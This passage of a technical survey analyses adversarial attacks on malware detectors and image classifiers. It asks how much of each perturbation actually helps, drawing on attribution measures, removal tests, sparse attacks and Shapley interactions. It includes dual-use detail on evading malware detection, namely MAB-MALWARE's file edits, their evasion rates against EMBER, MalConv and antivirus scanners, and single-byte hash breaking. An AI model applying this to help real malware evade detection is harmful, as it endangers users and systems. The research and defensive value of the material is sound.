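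The definition of "neutral" adds to the uncertainty because a change counts as neutral only if its attribution is exactly zero. An explanation method that estimates attributions from random samples will often return a tiny positive or negative number for a feature that has no effect. If the three neutral changes in the ten-feature file received random signs, on average 1.5 would count as helpful and 1.5 as opposing. PSPP would rise from 0.4 to 0.55 and PSPE from 0.3 to 0.45, which would move the file into the high-correlation group even though the attack had not changed.

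### Ten labels make a high score harder to reach

PSPP means something different for digits, because its first term averages over nine wrong labels. Suppose an attack makes a network read a 9 as an 8, and every changed pixel pushes away from the 9 and toward the 8, but toward no other digit. As an attack this is perfect, since none of the changes is wasted. Its precision is

PSPP = ½ · (1/9 + 1) = 0.556.

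A score of 1 would require every pixel to push toward all nine wrong digits at once. An attacker has no reason to want this, because misclassification takes only one wrong digit outranking the correct one.

This makes the 0.5 threshold much stricter for digits than for malware. If some of the changed pixels work like those in the example and the rest are neutral, PSPP is 0.556 times the share that helped, so it exceeds 0.5 only when more than 90% of the changed pixels helped. For a malware file, a share above 50% is enough. The digit network's HCR of 44% is therefore not comparable with the malware figures, and in some images below the threshold, a clear majority of the changed pixels may have helped.

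Amich and Eshete give a version for targeted attacks that avoids this problem. It replaces PSPP with the share of changed features that push toward the chosen wrong label, so the image in the example would score 1. They used the averaged form because their digit attack accepted any wrong label.

With ten labels, PSPP and PSPE can both count the same pixel. For example, a pixel that pushes toward the correct 9 and toward four wrong digits counts fully as an error in PSPE, but it also adds to PSPP because it pushes toward wrong labels. The two measures can add up to more than 1, so subtracting them from 1 doesn't give the neutral share for digits.

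A more basic problem is that PSPE uses only the correct label's score, while the network's choice depends on the gap between scores. Suppose the correct label is 9, and a changed pixel raises the score for 9 by 0.1 and the score for 8 by 0.4. The 8 gains 0.3 on the 9, so the attacker would want to keep the change, but PSPE counts it as an error. Some of the 49% of pixels counted as opposing in the digit experiment may be of this kind. An attribution for the difference between the two scores would give the right sign.

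### Which inputs does the high-correlation rate cover?

Under the published formula, an input counts toward HCR only if it evades the classifier, so HCR can't be higher than the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The reported HCR is higher than that share for both EMBER classifiers. LightGBM's accuracy after the attack was 56.06%, so it got 43.94% of inputs wrong, but its HCR is 95.03%. The deep neural network got 87.92% wrong and has an HCR of 96.72%. The version that Amich and Eshete published in conference proceedings in November 2021 has the same figures.

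The accuracy after the attack may include benign files, which the attacker had no reason to change, but that would not fully explain the results. About half of the EMBER test files are benign. If LightGBM labeled all of those correctly, they would account for 50 points of its 56.06% accuracy. The other 6.06 points would come from the roughly 12% of malware that it still detected. The attack would then have succeeded on 88% of the malware, which is much closer to 95% but still too low. The deep neural network's accuracy of 12.08% is far too low to include tens of thousands of untouched benign files, unless the network had somehow begun misclassifying most of them.

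That leaves at least two possibilities. The denominator may have been the inputs that evaded rather than all the attacked inputs, or the count may have left out the requirement to evade. The four invented files above show how much this matters:

| How HCR is calculated | Result for files A to D |
|---|---|
| As the formula states | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Among the files that evaded | 1 of 3, or 33% |
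| Without requiring evasion | 2 of 4, or 50% |

It is unclear from the paper whether the 95% for LightGBM refers only to files that evaded or to all attacked files. In the first case, about 42% of all attacked files both evaded and had mostly helpful changes. In the second, at least 51% of all attacked files had mostly helpful changes but still failed to evade.

Amich and Eshete plotted the PSPP of every attacked CuckooTrace file, and for four of the five classifiers, some files had a PSPP above 0.5 but did not evade detection. They found this unusual and suggested that a few opposing changes might decide the outcome or that the attributions might be inaccurate. Starting far above the detection threshold would also explain it. If a file starts 2.0 above the threshold and eight of its ten changes each lower the score by 0.1, its PSPP is 0.8, but the detector still flags it.

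For the other six classifiers, HCR is lower than the error rate, so their figures fit all three calculations, but what they mean depends on which one was used. The digit network misread 66.9% of the images and has an HCR of 44.31%. That HCR covers about two thirds of the misread images if it follows the formula, but only 44% of them if the denominator was the misread images alone.

The claim about loosely correlated inputs has the same problem, because the 45% is 100% minus the average HCR. Under the formula, that remainder includes every input on which the attack failed. For the digits, the remainder is about 56%, and 33 percentage points of it would be images the network still classified correctly. Those images never counted as evasions, so they are irrelevant to whether the evasion rate overstates the attack.

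This affects APE less, since its formula doesn't depend on whether an input evades the classifier. But the formula averages over all attacked inputs, while the text describes APE as covering the changes in "each evasive sample". If failed attacks contain more opposing changes than successful ones, which seems likely, including them raises APE above the share for evasions alone.

### Other attacks and later work

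Because Amich and Eshete chose their attacks for convenience, their shares don't apply to stronger attacks. A gradient attack produces no opposing changes against a two-label linear model, but it might produce many against a sharply curved network. They used one kind of attack per dataset, so they can't separate the effect of the attack from those of the features and the classifier.

Amich and Eshete's later paper, *EG-Booster*, turned to gradient attacks but used none of the four measures. It reported evasion rates and the average change in the number of altered features after the method removed some changes and added others. Because that average combines removals and additions, one can't convert it into PSPP or PSPE.

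As of December 2026, no other researchers appear to have repeated the 2021 experiments or used the four measures, so the estimates for these eight classifiers rest on a single study. Later work has mostly used attributions to decide where to make changes, then judged the attack by its overall success. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) describes one such study, on 6,000 Windows malware files, in which changes to regions with high SHAP values evaded a detector more often than randomly placed changes. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares attacks by their misclassification rates, which in one test were 73% for a SHAP-based attack and 52% for the fast gradient sign method. Neither comparison includes the share of changes that helped.

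## How much of a successful perturbation can be undone?

Amich and Eshete's figures depend on attributions, whose signs can be wrong, but a removal test doesn't use them. The tester takes an input that evaded the classifier, restores some of the changed features to their original values and runs the classifier again. If the label is still wrong, those changes weren't needed for the evasion, at least while the others were in place. The test uses only the label, so it also works on detectors that don't reveal a score.

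### The order of removal

In the ten-feature file from earlier, four helpful changes (−0.9 each), three neutral ones and three opposing ones (+0.4 each) move the score from +2.0 to −0.4, just below the threshold of 0. Suppose a tester goes through the ten changes once, undoing each one unless the file would then be detected again.

If the tester begins with the helpful changes, undoing any one of them would raise the score to +0.5, so all four stay. The tester can then undo the neutral and opposing changes. If the tester begins with the opposing changes instead, undoing them lowers the score to −1.6. The tester can then undo one helpful change, which raises the score to −0.7, but undoing another would raise it to +0.2.

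| Order of tests | Left after one pass | Score | Left after a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, neutral, opposing | four helpful changes | −1.6 | three helpful changes |
| Opposing, neutral, helpful | three helpful changes | −0.7 | three helpful changes |

So a single pass classifies 60% of the perturbation as redundant in one order and 70% in the other. The order matters even though the changes in this file don't interact, because each test checks only whether the score is above the threshold, and earlier removals have already moved the score.

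A sufficient subset is a part of the perturbation that still flips the label when the tester undoes the rest. If δ_S keeps the changes in a set S and sets all the others to zero, S is sufficient when f(x + δ_S) ≠ y. A sufficient subset is irreducible if undoing any one of its changes brings the correct label back. Repeated passes always end in an irreducible subset, but it may not be the smallest sufficient one. Suppose a file has a margin of 2.0, change A lowers its score by 2.5, and changes B, C and D lower it by 0.8 each. A tester who tries A first can undo it, because the other three together lower the score by 2.4, which is still enough to flip the label. Undoing any of those three would then restore the correct label, so the test ends with three changes, although A alone would have been enough.

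Interactions between changes can also hide redundancy. Suppose a detector flags a file when the size stated in its header differs from its real size, and an attack has changed both. Undoing either change alone creates a mismatch and the file is detected again, so a tester who undoes one change at a time keeps both. The file might still evade detection if both were undone together.

A tester might have to try every combination of changes to be certain of finding the smallest subset, which means 1,024 combinations for ten changes and vastly more for an image. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even removing one feature at a time is slow. *What made you do this?* (2018) introduced a procedure of this kind to explain ordinary predictions. It masks features step by step to find a small set whose values alone give the same decision. According to *Overinterpretation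 reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), the number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of features, which is on the order of 2.5 billion runs for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. That paper's faster version uses gradients to mask many pixels at once. Its subsets are always sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the slow version.

### Removing edits from malware

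*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct removal test on malware, using an attack tool that removes its own unnecessary edits. The test used 5,000 Windows malware files that showed malicious behaviour in a test environment and that more than 80% of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged. The tool receives only the detector's label. It applies edits from a fixed list, such as appending data or renaming a section of the file, until the file evades detection or the attempts run out.

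Two of the targets were machine-learning detectors: EMBER's tree-based classifier and MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The tool evaded MalConv with 97.7% of the files and EMBER with 74.4%, averaged over five runs. The EMBER result seems to hold up elsewhere, as *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites 76.5% from the developers of a rival tool.

After each evasion, the tool tests the edits one at a time by rebuilding the file from the original without that edit and resubmitting it to the detector. If the file still evades detection, the tool permanently drops the edit. Otherwise it tries smaller substitutes, such as appending a single byte instead of a block of data, and keeps the first that still works. In an example from Song and colleagues, an attack makes three edits. The file still evades detection without the first edit but not without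 the second, and smaller edits can replace the second and third.

Song and colleagues found that mostly only one or two edits were essential and the rest were redundant.

The procedure makes a single pass, so it can leave an edit that a second pass would remove. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) explains that the removal works well because the tool treats edits as independent. That is a reasonable assumption about the files, since most of these edits produce the same file in any order, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest set of edits. The changes in the ten-feature file are fully independent, and one pass can still leave four when three would be enough.

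One edit can change many features. For both machine-learning detectors, the most important edit was appending data to the end of the file. EMBER's features include a histogram with an entry for each of the 256 possible byte values, and appending a large block of data can shift nearly all of these entries. It can also change the file's size, a second histogram that combines byte values with entropy, and statistics about text strings. In their list of the features that each edit affects, Song and colleagues group both histograms under "data distribution".

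The finding is therefore compatible with a low share of helpful feature changes. Suppose one appended block shifts 400 features, of which 150 lower the malware score, 100 leave it unchanged and 150 raise it. The removal test counts the block as one essential edit, even though only 37.5% of the feature changes helped. The test cannot separate the 150 helpful shifts from the others because they all come from the same block. A tester could reset individual features in feature space, but the result might not correspond to any real program.

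Song and colleagues also attacked three commercial antivirus products' static scanners, which judge a file without running it. With 1,000 files, the evasion rates were roughly 32% to 48%, well below those for the machine-learning detectors. But changing a single byte was enough for 33 files to evade one product, 32 to evade another and 3 to evade the third, while edits of a few bytes had almost no effect on EMBER and MalConv.

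A likely reason is that antivirus scanners rely partly on exact matches. If a scanner recognises a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from all its bytes, changing any byte breaks the match. Changing one byte barely affects a classifier that combines thousands of numbers, but adding a large block of harmless data can outweigh the signs of malware. Song and colleagues therefore warn against calling the machine-learning models more robust just because evading them takes more bytes. Here, the number of bytes an attack needs and the number of files it gets through rank the targets in opposite orders.

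Which edits are enough to evade detection also depends on the detector. In 2026, Jurečková and colleagues used the tool to attack random forests they had trained to recognise three malware families. Evasion rates reached 90% against both ordinary detectors and detectors retrained once on evasive files. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the rates fell to between 0% and 1.89%. Because the tool removes redundant edits, the evasive files probably differed from the original malware mainly in edits that helped them evade detection, which may have made them useful training examples.

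### Randomly removing image noise

Image noise is easier to remove in parts, because a tester can restore each pixel separately. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-152, a large photograph classifier, on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then removed between 30% and 80% of the noise at random to test how well a defence would work if it could remove noise without damaging the image.

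The classifier correctly classified 79% of the unaltered images. One-step gradient noise, limited to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, reduced that to 11%. Removing half of the noise barely changed accuracy, and removing 80% raised it only to 17%. The remaining fifth of the noise still caused 62 of the original 68 points of accuracy loss. Ordinary random noise had no obvious effect on the classifier, so graininess alone does not explain the remaining loss.

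It is tempting to conclude that four fifths of the changes did nothing. But a linear model, in which every change can help, would give much the same result. Undoing a random 80% of the changes in such a model leaves about a fifth of the total push, which is what the full perturbation would give with a limit of 1.6 instead of 8. Niu and colleagues also measured accuracy under the full noise at smaller limits, so it is possible to compare:

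| Limit per pixel | Noise removed | Equivalent limit in a linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 8 | 11% |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 2 | none | 2 | 11% |
| 1 | none | 1 | 16% |

The linear model predicts an accuracy between 11% and 16% after the removal, and the actual accuracy was only slightly higher. The linear model also explains why removing half of the noise made so little difference. The remaining half is equivalent to noise with a limit of 4, and full noise at that limit reduced accuracy to about 10%. The experiment mainly shows that the perturbation was several times larger than necessary for most images.

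With a limit of 1, less of the noise was redundant. Removing 80% of it raised accuracy from 16% to about 50%, still nearly 30 points below the figure for unaltered images. Repeated-step noise did more damage when complete, reducing accuracy to almost zero, but one-step noise remained more effective after partial removal. Niu and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger distortions in one-step noise.

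Random removal usually finds a much larger sufficient subset than a careful search would. If an image needs 20 particular perturbed pixels to stay misclassified and the tester undoes 80% of the perturbation at random, the chance that all 20 survive is about one in 10¹⁴. The test would therefore make the image appear to need nearly all of its noise.

### Attacks that search for few pixels

Sparse attacks search from the start for a small set of pixels that is enough to fool the classifier, instead of reducing a large perturbation afterwards. Their results show how few changed pixels can fool it. But because these attacks usually allow each chosen pixel to change by any amount, the results don't show how many pixels of an ordinary, faint perturbation are enough.

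Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, gave an early demonstration on large photographs. Their attack treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat and changes one value at a time, choosing the one with the most influence and moving on when that value reaches the end of its allowed range. On 4,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, it changed the label every time, and typically altered about 0.21% of the pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 105. (They counted any change from the network's own first label, even if that label was wrong.)

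The choice of pixels mattered a great deal. When Modas and colleagues picked the same number of values at random and set them to the darkest or brightest level, the label changed for only 10% to 18% of the images. The allowed brightness range mattered too. An earlier method that seemed to need just 0.037% of the pixels used brightness values that no image can contain. When Modas and colleagues clipped those values to the valid range, the method's success rate on one network fell from almost 100% to 13%.

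Newer attacks find smaller sets. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, add a penalty for the number of changed values to the attack's objective. A plain count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes, so it has no useful slope to follow. They replace it with a smooth approximation,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small number such as 0.001. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and approaches 1 as the change grows. After each step, the attack also undoes every change below a certain size. It raises that cutoff while the image fools the network and lowers it when the network recovers, which amounts to running a removal test throughout the search. Without this step, the attack altered every value in the image, many of them only slightly.

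| Images | Values per image | Networks | Median number of changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 2 | 9 and 16 |
| CIFAR-10, small colour pictures | 3,072 | 4 | 11 to 32 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 4 | 3 to 23 |

The attack succeeded on every image in these tests. The counts are of individual colour values, three per colour pixel, so they aren't directly comparable with pixel counts.

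These counts are also upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. On the MNIST network where σ-zero needed a median of 16 values, SparseFool needed 469. Someone with only the SparseFool result might have concluded that the network could withstand hundreds of changed pixels.

Another way to measure the same thing is to fix the number of changed pixels and see how often the classifier is still right. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) does this with an attack that repeatedly swaps some of its changed pixels for others. The attack uses gradients to choose which swaps to try, and keeps a swap only if running the network confirms an improvement.

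| Images and network | Pixels changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 5 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks hardened against faint noise | 20 | 3.1% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks hardened against sparse attacks | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 50 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, the most resistant of four hardened networks | 50 | 26.4% |

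Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and fifty are about 0.1% of an ImageNet image. At five pixels, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 26.7% under σ-zero and 6.0% under the newer attack. The comparison somewhat favours the newer attack, because σ-zero tries to minimise the number of pixels changed in each image rather than to succeed within a fixed limit.

The same paper tests whether slopes can predict which changed pixels an attack doesn't need. On the four hardened ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effect on the attack was about 0.64 for undoing a changed pixel, but at most 0.12 for changing a new one. On the two networks hardened against sparse attacks, both correlations were negative, so a tester who used slopes to decide which changes to undo would tend to choose the wrong pixels.

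Some attacks take this shortcut anyway. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns networks whose units communicate in pulses, undoes the pixel changes in order of estimated influence, weakest first. When the correct label returns, the method classes the pixels already undone as "redundant" and the rest as "necessary". On the ten-feature file, this order would give the best answer, leaving three helpful changes.

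But the method ignores whether a change's influence helps or opposes the attack, so it can mark an opposing change as necessary. Suppose a file starts with a score of +2.0, and three changes move it by −0.8, +1.2 and −3.0, for a final score of −0.6. Undoing the weakest change, −0.8, raises the score to +0.2, so the removal stops with all three changes marked as necessary. The +1.2 change works against the attack, and the −3.0 change would have been enough alone.

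### Why a redundant change can still have helped

A removal test can prove that an attack would have succeeded without certain changes, but not that those changes had no effect. If a file has a margin of 2.0 and two changes each lower its score by 2.5, the file still evades detection after the tester undoes either one. Each change is redundant while the other is present, but undoing both restores detection.

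Ordinary predictions can have several sufficient subsets too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a drink review in which either "tastes" and "good" or "tastes" and "refreshing" are enough for the model's prediction. Many explanation methods return only one such subset, so a reader who saw only the first pair might assume that "refreshing" played no part.

Niu and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated-step image noise with a limit of 8. They split the noise into four bands, one with the coarse variation and three with fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Removing any single band left accuracy at 2% or lower, so no single band seemed necessary to the attack. Removing all but the fine diagonal detail raised accuracy to 70%, so at least one of the three removed bands must have contributed substantially.

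Changes that are redundant against one classifier may be needed to fool another. A set of changes that is barely sufficient for one network has little margin on others. The perturbations that Modas and colleagues found with SparseFool changed the label on every image for the targeted network, but on only 8% to 28% of images for other networks.

How much of a perturbation can be undone can also depend on how the tester removes changes. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) divided each image into blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and measured how much undoing the changes in each block weakened the attack. They then excluded the least influential blocks and reran the attack on the remaining ones. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, this reduced the number of values that one attack on a ResNet changed from about 268,000 per image to about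 21,000, and the attack still succeeded every time.

This doesn't show that 92% of the original changes were redundant, because Xu and colleagues let the attack choose new values for the remaining pixels. The overall size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squares, rose slightly from 0.697 to 0.727. Without those new values, the original changes to the same 21,000 values might not have been enough.

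## What do the changed pixels of an image contribute, alone and together?

Undoing changes one at a time can mislead when pixels work as a pair or can substitute for each other. Shapley values account for this by averaging each change's effect over combinations of the other changes. The players in the game are now the attacker's changes instead of an input's features, as they were earlier, and the starting point is the unaltered image.

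### Changes as players

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, set up this game for targeted attacks on image classifiers. They take any set S of the pixel changes, apply only those to the original image, and compute the payoff

z(S) = g_t(x + δ_S) − g_y(x + δ_S),

where g_t is the network's score for the target label and g_y is its score for the true label. With no changes, the payoff z(∅) is normally negative, because the true label is ahead. With the full set of changes, Ω, it is positive if the target has overtaken the true label. The attack's total effect is the difference, z(Ω) − z(∅).

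In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) handle untargeted attacks by replacing the target with the highest-scoring wrong label. The payoff is then positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so any S with a positive payoff is a sufficient subset.

If the attack made n changes, the Shapley value of change i is

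φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ z(S ∪ {i}) − z(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of changes that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of changes in S. The second bracket is the amount by which change i raises the payoff when the changes in S are already in place. The first is the probability that exactly those changes come before i if someone applies all n in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise over all possible orders. In any one order, the rises add up to the attack's total effect, so the averages do too:

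φ₁ + … + φₙ = z(Ω) − z(∅).

This game avoids two problems with Amich and Eshete's measures. It compares each altered value with the original value instead of zero. It also uses the gap between two scores, so a pixel that raises both gets credit if it raises the wrong label's score more.

When the score is a simple sum, each change's Shapley value equals its own effect on the score. In the ten-feature file, if the payoff is the drop in the malware score, the value is 0.9 for each helpful change, 0 for each neutral one and −0.4 for each opposing one. These values add up to 2.4, which is the total drop in the score, from +2.0 to −0.4.

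### Two pixels that work only together

Suppose an attack changes two pixels, A and B. The true label starts 1 point ahead, so the payoff is −1. Changing either pixel alone leaves the payoff at −1, but changing both raises it to +1, a total effect of 2, and flips the label.

Each change has an effect of 0 when tested alone, so both would seem neutral. Undoing one change while keeping the other gives 2 for each, and the total of 4 is twice the effect of the whole attack. The Shapley value gives 1 to each, because a pixel adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes first and 2 in the half where it comes second.

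The interaction between A and B is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

I = z({A, B}) − z({A}) − z({B}) + z(∅).

Here the interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so it accounts for the attack's whole effect. A negative interaction means that the changes have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, for example if changing either pixel alone would raise the payoff to +1 and changing the other too would add nothing.

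| Pair of changes | Each tested alone | Each undone | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only together | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Either one is enough | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, although the attack needs both pixels in one row and only one pixel in the other. The Shapley values alone therefore don't show how many of the changes were redundant.

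With more than two changes, the interaction between a pair depends on which others are in place, so Wang, Ren and colleagues average over those combinations too. They also prove a useful shortcut. The average interaction over all pairs is

1/(n − 1) · average over i of { [z(Ω) − z(Ω∖{i})] − [z({i}) − z(∅)] }.

The first square bracket is the effect of undoing change i, and the second is its effect alone. Together, the two simple tests, which give such different results for A and B, therefore measure how much the changes interact on average. For A and B, the shortcut gives 2 − 0 = 2. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

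Wang, Ren and colleagues also argue that multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks, and they link large interactions to poor transfer to other networks.

### Dividing a joint effect

The Shapley value splits a joint effect equally among the changes that produce it, but other splits are possible. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) gives the example of a score x₁x₂², where both inputs move from 0 to 1. The score rises by 1, and neither input has any effect alone, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. The paper's method moves the inputs in small steps instead of all at once. With very fine steps, x₁ gets ⅓ and x₂ gets ⅔, because x₂ is squared and so accounts for more of the rise along the way.

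The method of splitting a joint effect can change the sign of a feature's share. In a test on a heart-disease classifier, Belahcen and Mussard examined a joint effect of 0.0103 from three changed measurements, including cholesterol. Equal splitting gave cholesterol +0.0034, and the stepwise method gave it −0.0044. They call the positive value an error. For an attack on an image, the choice seems to depend more on what one wants to know. An equal split is reasonable for measuring what happens when a tester applies or undoes whole changes, because intermediate values are then irrelevant.

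Belahcen and Mussard also applied both methods to a pair of MNIST digits, a 1 and a 7 that differed noticeably in 109 pixels. Both were real digits, so this was not an attack, but the calculation is the same. Most of the credit for the network's change from 1 to 7 went to the pixels that form the top bar and upper-right hook of the 7. Other pixels had negative values because they worked against the change, either by preserving the upright stroke of the 1 or by adding ink where a 7 usually has none.

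They then changed the pixels one by one, in order of their estimated contribution. Changing four or five of the 109, depending on the method, was enough to raise the network's probability for 7 to at least 50%. When they instead started with the pixels whose brightness differed most, they needed 14, so the size of a pixel's change was a poor guide to its contribution.

### Which regions make an attack cheaper?

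Wang, Lin and colleagues did two analyses that are easy to confuse. One measures how much an attacker gains from being able to change a particular part of the image. The players are 64 regions in an 8-by-8 grid, and the payoff is the reduction in the size of the perturbation needed to reach the target label. For each sampled combination of regions, they reran the attack with all the other regions blocked. No attack is possible if the whole image is blocked, so they added a border that the attack could change instead.

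They measured the size of the changes with the L₂ norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Changing more pixels by the same amount does not increase the L∞ norm, just as it does not bring an image closer to the limit ε. In a photograph of a girl, the L∞ noise therefore spread evenly over the whole image, while the attributions were concentrated on her face. The L₂ noise was usually strongest in the regions with high attributions.

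To compare the two attacks, Wang, Lin and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. They added up the smaller of the two values in each region and divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps would score 1. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the overlap was 0.76 for the attributions and 0.50 for the noise magnitudes. The attributions also overlapped more in the other 11 combinations of network and dataset, scoring 0.68 to 0.75 against 0.47 to 0.67 for the magnitudes. This suggests the two attacks depend on much the same regions even though their noise looks different.

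However, each figure comes from only ten images, and the score depends partly on how the values in the maps are spread. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5, so the magnitudes may have had little in common. But two unrelated maps with most of their values between 0.4 and 0.6 would score nearly 0.9. Without a comparison with shuffled maps, it is hard to know how much agreement 0.76 represents.

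Some regions had negative attributions, meaning that access to them raised the cost of the attack on average. A perfect attack shouldn't produce these, because it could leave an unhelpful region unchanged and keep the same cost (assuming that the border stays available throughout). The negative values therefore probably show that the search sometimes found a worse perturbation when it had more pixels to choose from. They don't show that the finished perturbation contained opposing changes in those regions.

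More recent work also suggests that spreading noise evenly is wasteful. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) tests an attack that shifts a fixed amount of noise toward the locations it estimates matter most. On ImageNet, the share of the noise in the top 10% of locations rose from 10.5% to 21.2%, and the attack's success rate rose from 24.0% to 40.8%. The average change per pixel value was no larger than in the comparison attacks, but the largest change was larger. A strict limit on the change to each pixel would therefore have prevented some of this gain.

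### Groups of pixels in a finished perturbation

In their other analysis, Wang, Lin and colleagues kept the perturbation fixed and looked for pixels that interact. They started with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and repeatedly merged neighbouring blocks with strong interactions into larger groups. The groups often didn't match anything recognisable in the picture. For example, one covered a girl's neck, hair and several other areas.

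These groups are difficult to interpret because the method merged blocks with a strong interaction, whether positive or negative. The pixels in a group may therefore have strengthened or weakened each other's effects. The published formula for interaction also misses any joint effect that arises entirely within the group, in perturbations of any size. It takes the Shapley value of the group treated as a single unit and subtracts the individual Shapley values of its pixels. For A and B, this gives 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, although they work only together, because their individual Shapley values already include the joint effect.

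The 2020 formula by Wang, Ren and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves out the other pixel when calculating each pixel's separate contribution. For A and B, it gives 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. Wang, Lin and colleagues used a sampled approximation in their experiments, so their groups may not follow the published formula exactly, but it is unclear how well the groups capture cooperation between pixels.

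With that caution, they compared ordinary networks with networks given adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. They used images of ten bird species and of everyday objects from the Pascal VOC collection. In each pair of figures below, the ordinary network comes first.

| Images and network | Groups mainly on the object | Groups that mainly affected the true label's score |
|---|---|---|
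| Birds, ResNet-18 | 63.8% → 80.8% | 62.8% → 77.9% |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 69.0% → 78.6% | 44.0% → 68.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 62.6% → 84.9% | 58.2% → 82.8% |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-18 | 55.6% → 90.4% | 34.9% → 55.3% |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-34 | 66.2% → 85.7% | 43.8% → 63.1% |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 60.8% → 89.2% | 31.6% → 48.2% |

In all six comparisons, a larger share of the groups lay on the object rather than the background after adversarial training, and a larger share mainly affected the true label's score rather than the target's. All the images were cropped around the object, which probably raises the figures in the first column for both kinds of network.

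Wang, Lin and colleagues undid each group and recorded only the absolute size of the effect on the true label's score. A group that raised the score by 0.5 would count the same as one that lowered it by 0.5. They describe the groups in the last column as lowering the score, but the table can't show how many raised it and so weakened the attack.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence that pixels act jointly. The researchers measured interactions between pairs of pixels while varying how many other pixels were visible. They found that attacks mainly altered the interactions that arise when most of the image is visible, and they treated the effects of single pixels as small enough to ignore. However, they hid a pixel by setting it to an average value instead of restoring its value from before the attack,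 so their results describe how the network combines parts of an image and don't measure what each change contributes.

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained to rely less on interactions involving most of the input were the most robust to attack, and those trained to rely less on interactions involving few other inputs were the least robust. This fits the earlier finding, although the training also changed how well the networks fitted their data.

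### Suppression and promotion

A targeted attack can narrow the gap between the true label's score and the target label's by lowering the first (suppression), raising the second (promotion), or both. Xu and colleagues measured both effects by undoing the attack's changes block by block. Let d₀ be the amount that undoing a block raises the true label's score, and d_t the amount that it lowers the target's. They call the block promotion-dominated if d_t is more than twice d₀, suppression-dominated if d₀ is more than twice d_t, and balanced otherwise.

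One attack made a network label a photograph of a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog. The changes on the dog's face mostly suppressed the spaniel label, while those in the area that the network associated with a bullfrog's face mostly promoted the bullfrog label. In another example, where the attack changed the label from badger to computer, most blocks promoted the computer label.

An attack can need much more noise without promotion. Xu and colleagues reran an attack that made a classifier label a flatworm as a knot, this time allowing changes only in the region most associated with the flatworm. The peak in their distortion map rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Across 5,000 images, they also found that a block's influence matched the strength of its noise least well for the gradient-sign attack, which changes every pixel.

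This undo test could have counted blocks that work against the attack, but Xu and colleagues replaced every negative effect with a tiny positive number, which can make such a block look helpful. For example, if the changes in one block raise the target's score by 0.2 and the true label's score by 0.9, they set the attack back by 0.7. The test keeps the 0.2, replaces the effect on the true label with the tiny number, and classifies the block as promotion-dominated. If the changes lower the target's score and raise the true label's, the test replaces both effects with the same tiny number and classifies the block as "balanced".

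The scores of different labels are also not independent. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain this by the way networks store information. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them separate, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. In the final layer, label c has a list of weights w_c. If an attack shifts the layer's input along w_t − w_s, away from the source label s and toward the target t, the score for c changes in proportion to

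w_c · (w_t − w_s).

One shift can therefore lower the source label's score, raise the target's and change the scores of unrelated labels. In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, an attack that changed the predicted label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

They tested the explanation on CIFAR-10 by putting a narrow layer just before the network's output. With only two units in that layer for ten labels, the formula's predictions for the unrelated labels had a correlation of 0.89 with the pixel changes' actual effect on those labels. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16, so overlap at the output explains much less when the layer has enough units to keep the labels apart.

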